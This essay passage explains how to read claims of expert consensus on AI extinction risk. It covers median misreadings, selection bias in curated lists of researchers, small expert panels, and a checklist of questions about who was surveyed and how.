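Readers can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how worried researchers are. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. If 95 out of 100 researchers put the chance at zero and the other five put it at 90%, then 5% of them expect such an outcome, but the median is zero. If all 100 put the chance at 5%, the median is 5%, but none of them expects it. In the 2023 survey, 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad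 outcome at least a 5% chance.

Apparent agreement sometimes comes from how the people were chosen. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2015) concludes that AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into risks is good. The article relies on a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who profiled only prestigious researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term singularity. He compared them with sceptics he had read about in articles. Choosing people this way can't show how common either view is. The conclusion is also so mild that few people on either side would dispute it.

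Lists of famous names have the same problem, because a writer can support almost any number by choosing whom to quote. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction and Elon Musk's of up to 20%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who considers it practically zero.

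Claims that experts disagree also need evidence. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) write in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* that there is no consensus on whether or how AI might cause extinction. Their article is based on the views of five experts, too few to show how opinion is distributed, but the much larger surveys support the same conclusion.

### Questions to ask when experts are said to agree

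1. Who are the experts, and do they know about the particular danger in the claim?
2. Who chose them, how many received the question, and how many answered?
3. Did they accept a probability, a level of concern, a priority or a policy?
4. What share of them agreed, and how far away were the others?
5. Did they judge separately, and do the same people appear in several of the sources?
6. What evidence did they rely on, and what would have changed their minds?
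7. Have they been right about similar questions before?
8. When did they answer?

Axios says that experts "generally worry about two broad paths", but the article cites no survey. The finding that AI researchers want safety research to have more priority has better support. Grace and colleagues name the conferences and journals they used to find the researchers, and they publish the survey's response rate, wording and date. But the 70% who wanted more priority are a large majority, not a consensus, and they were asked what society should do, not how AI is likely to cause harm.
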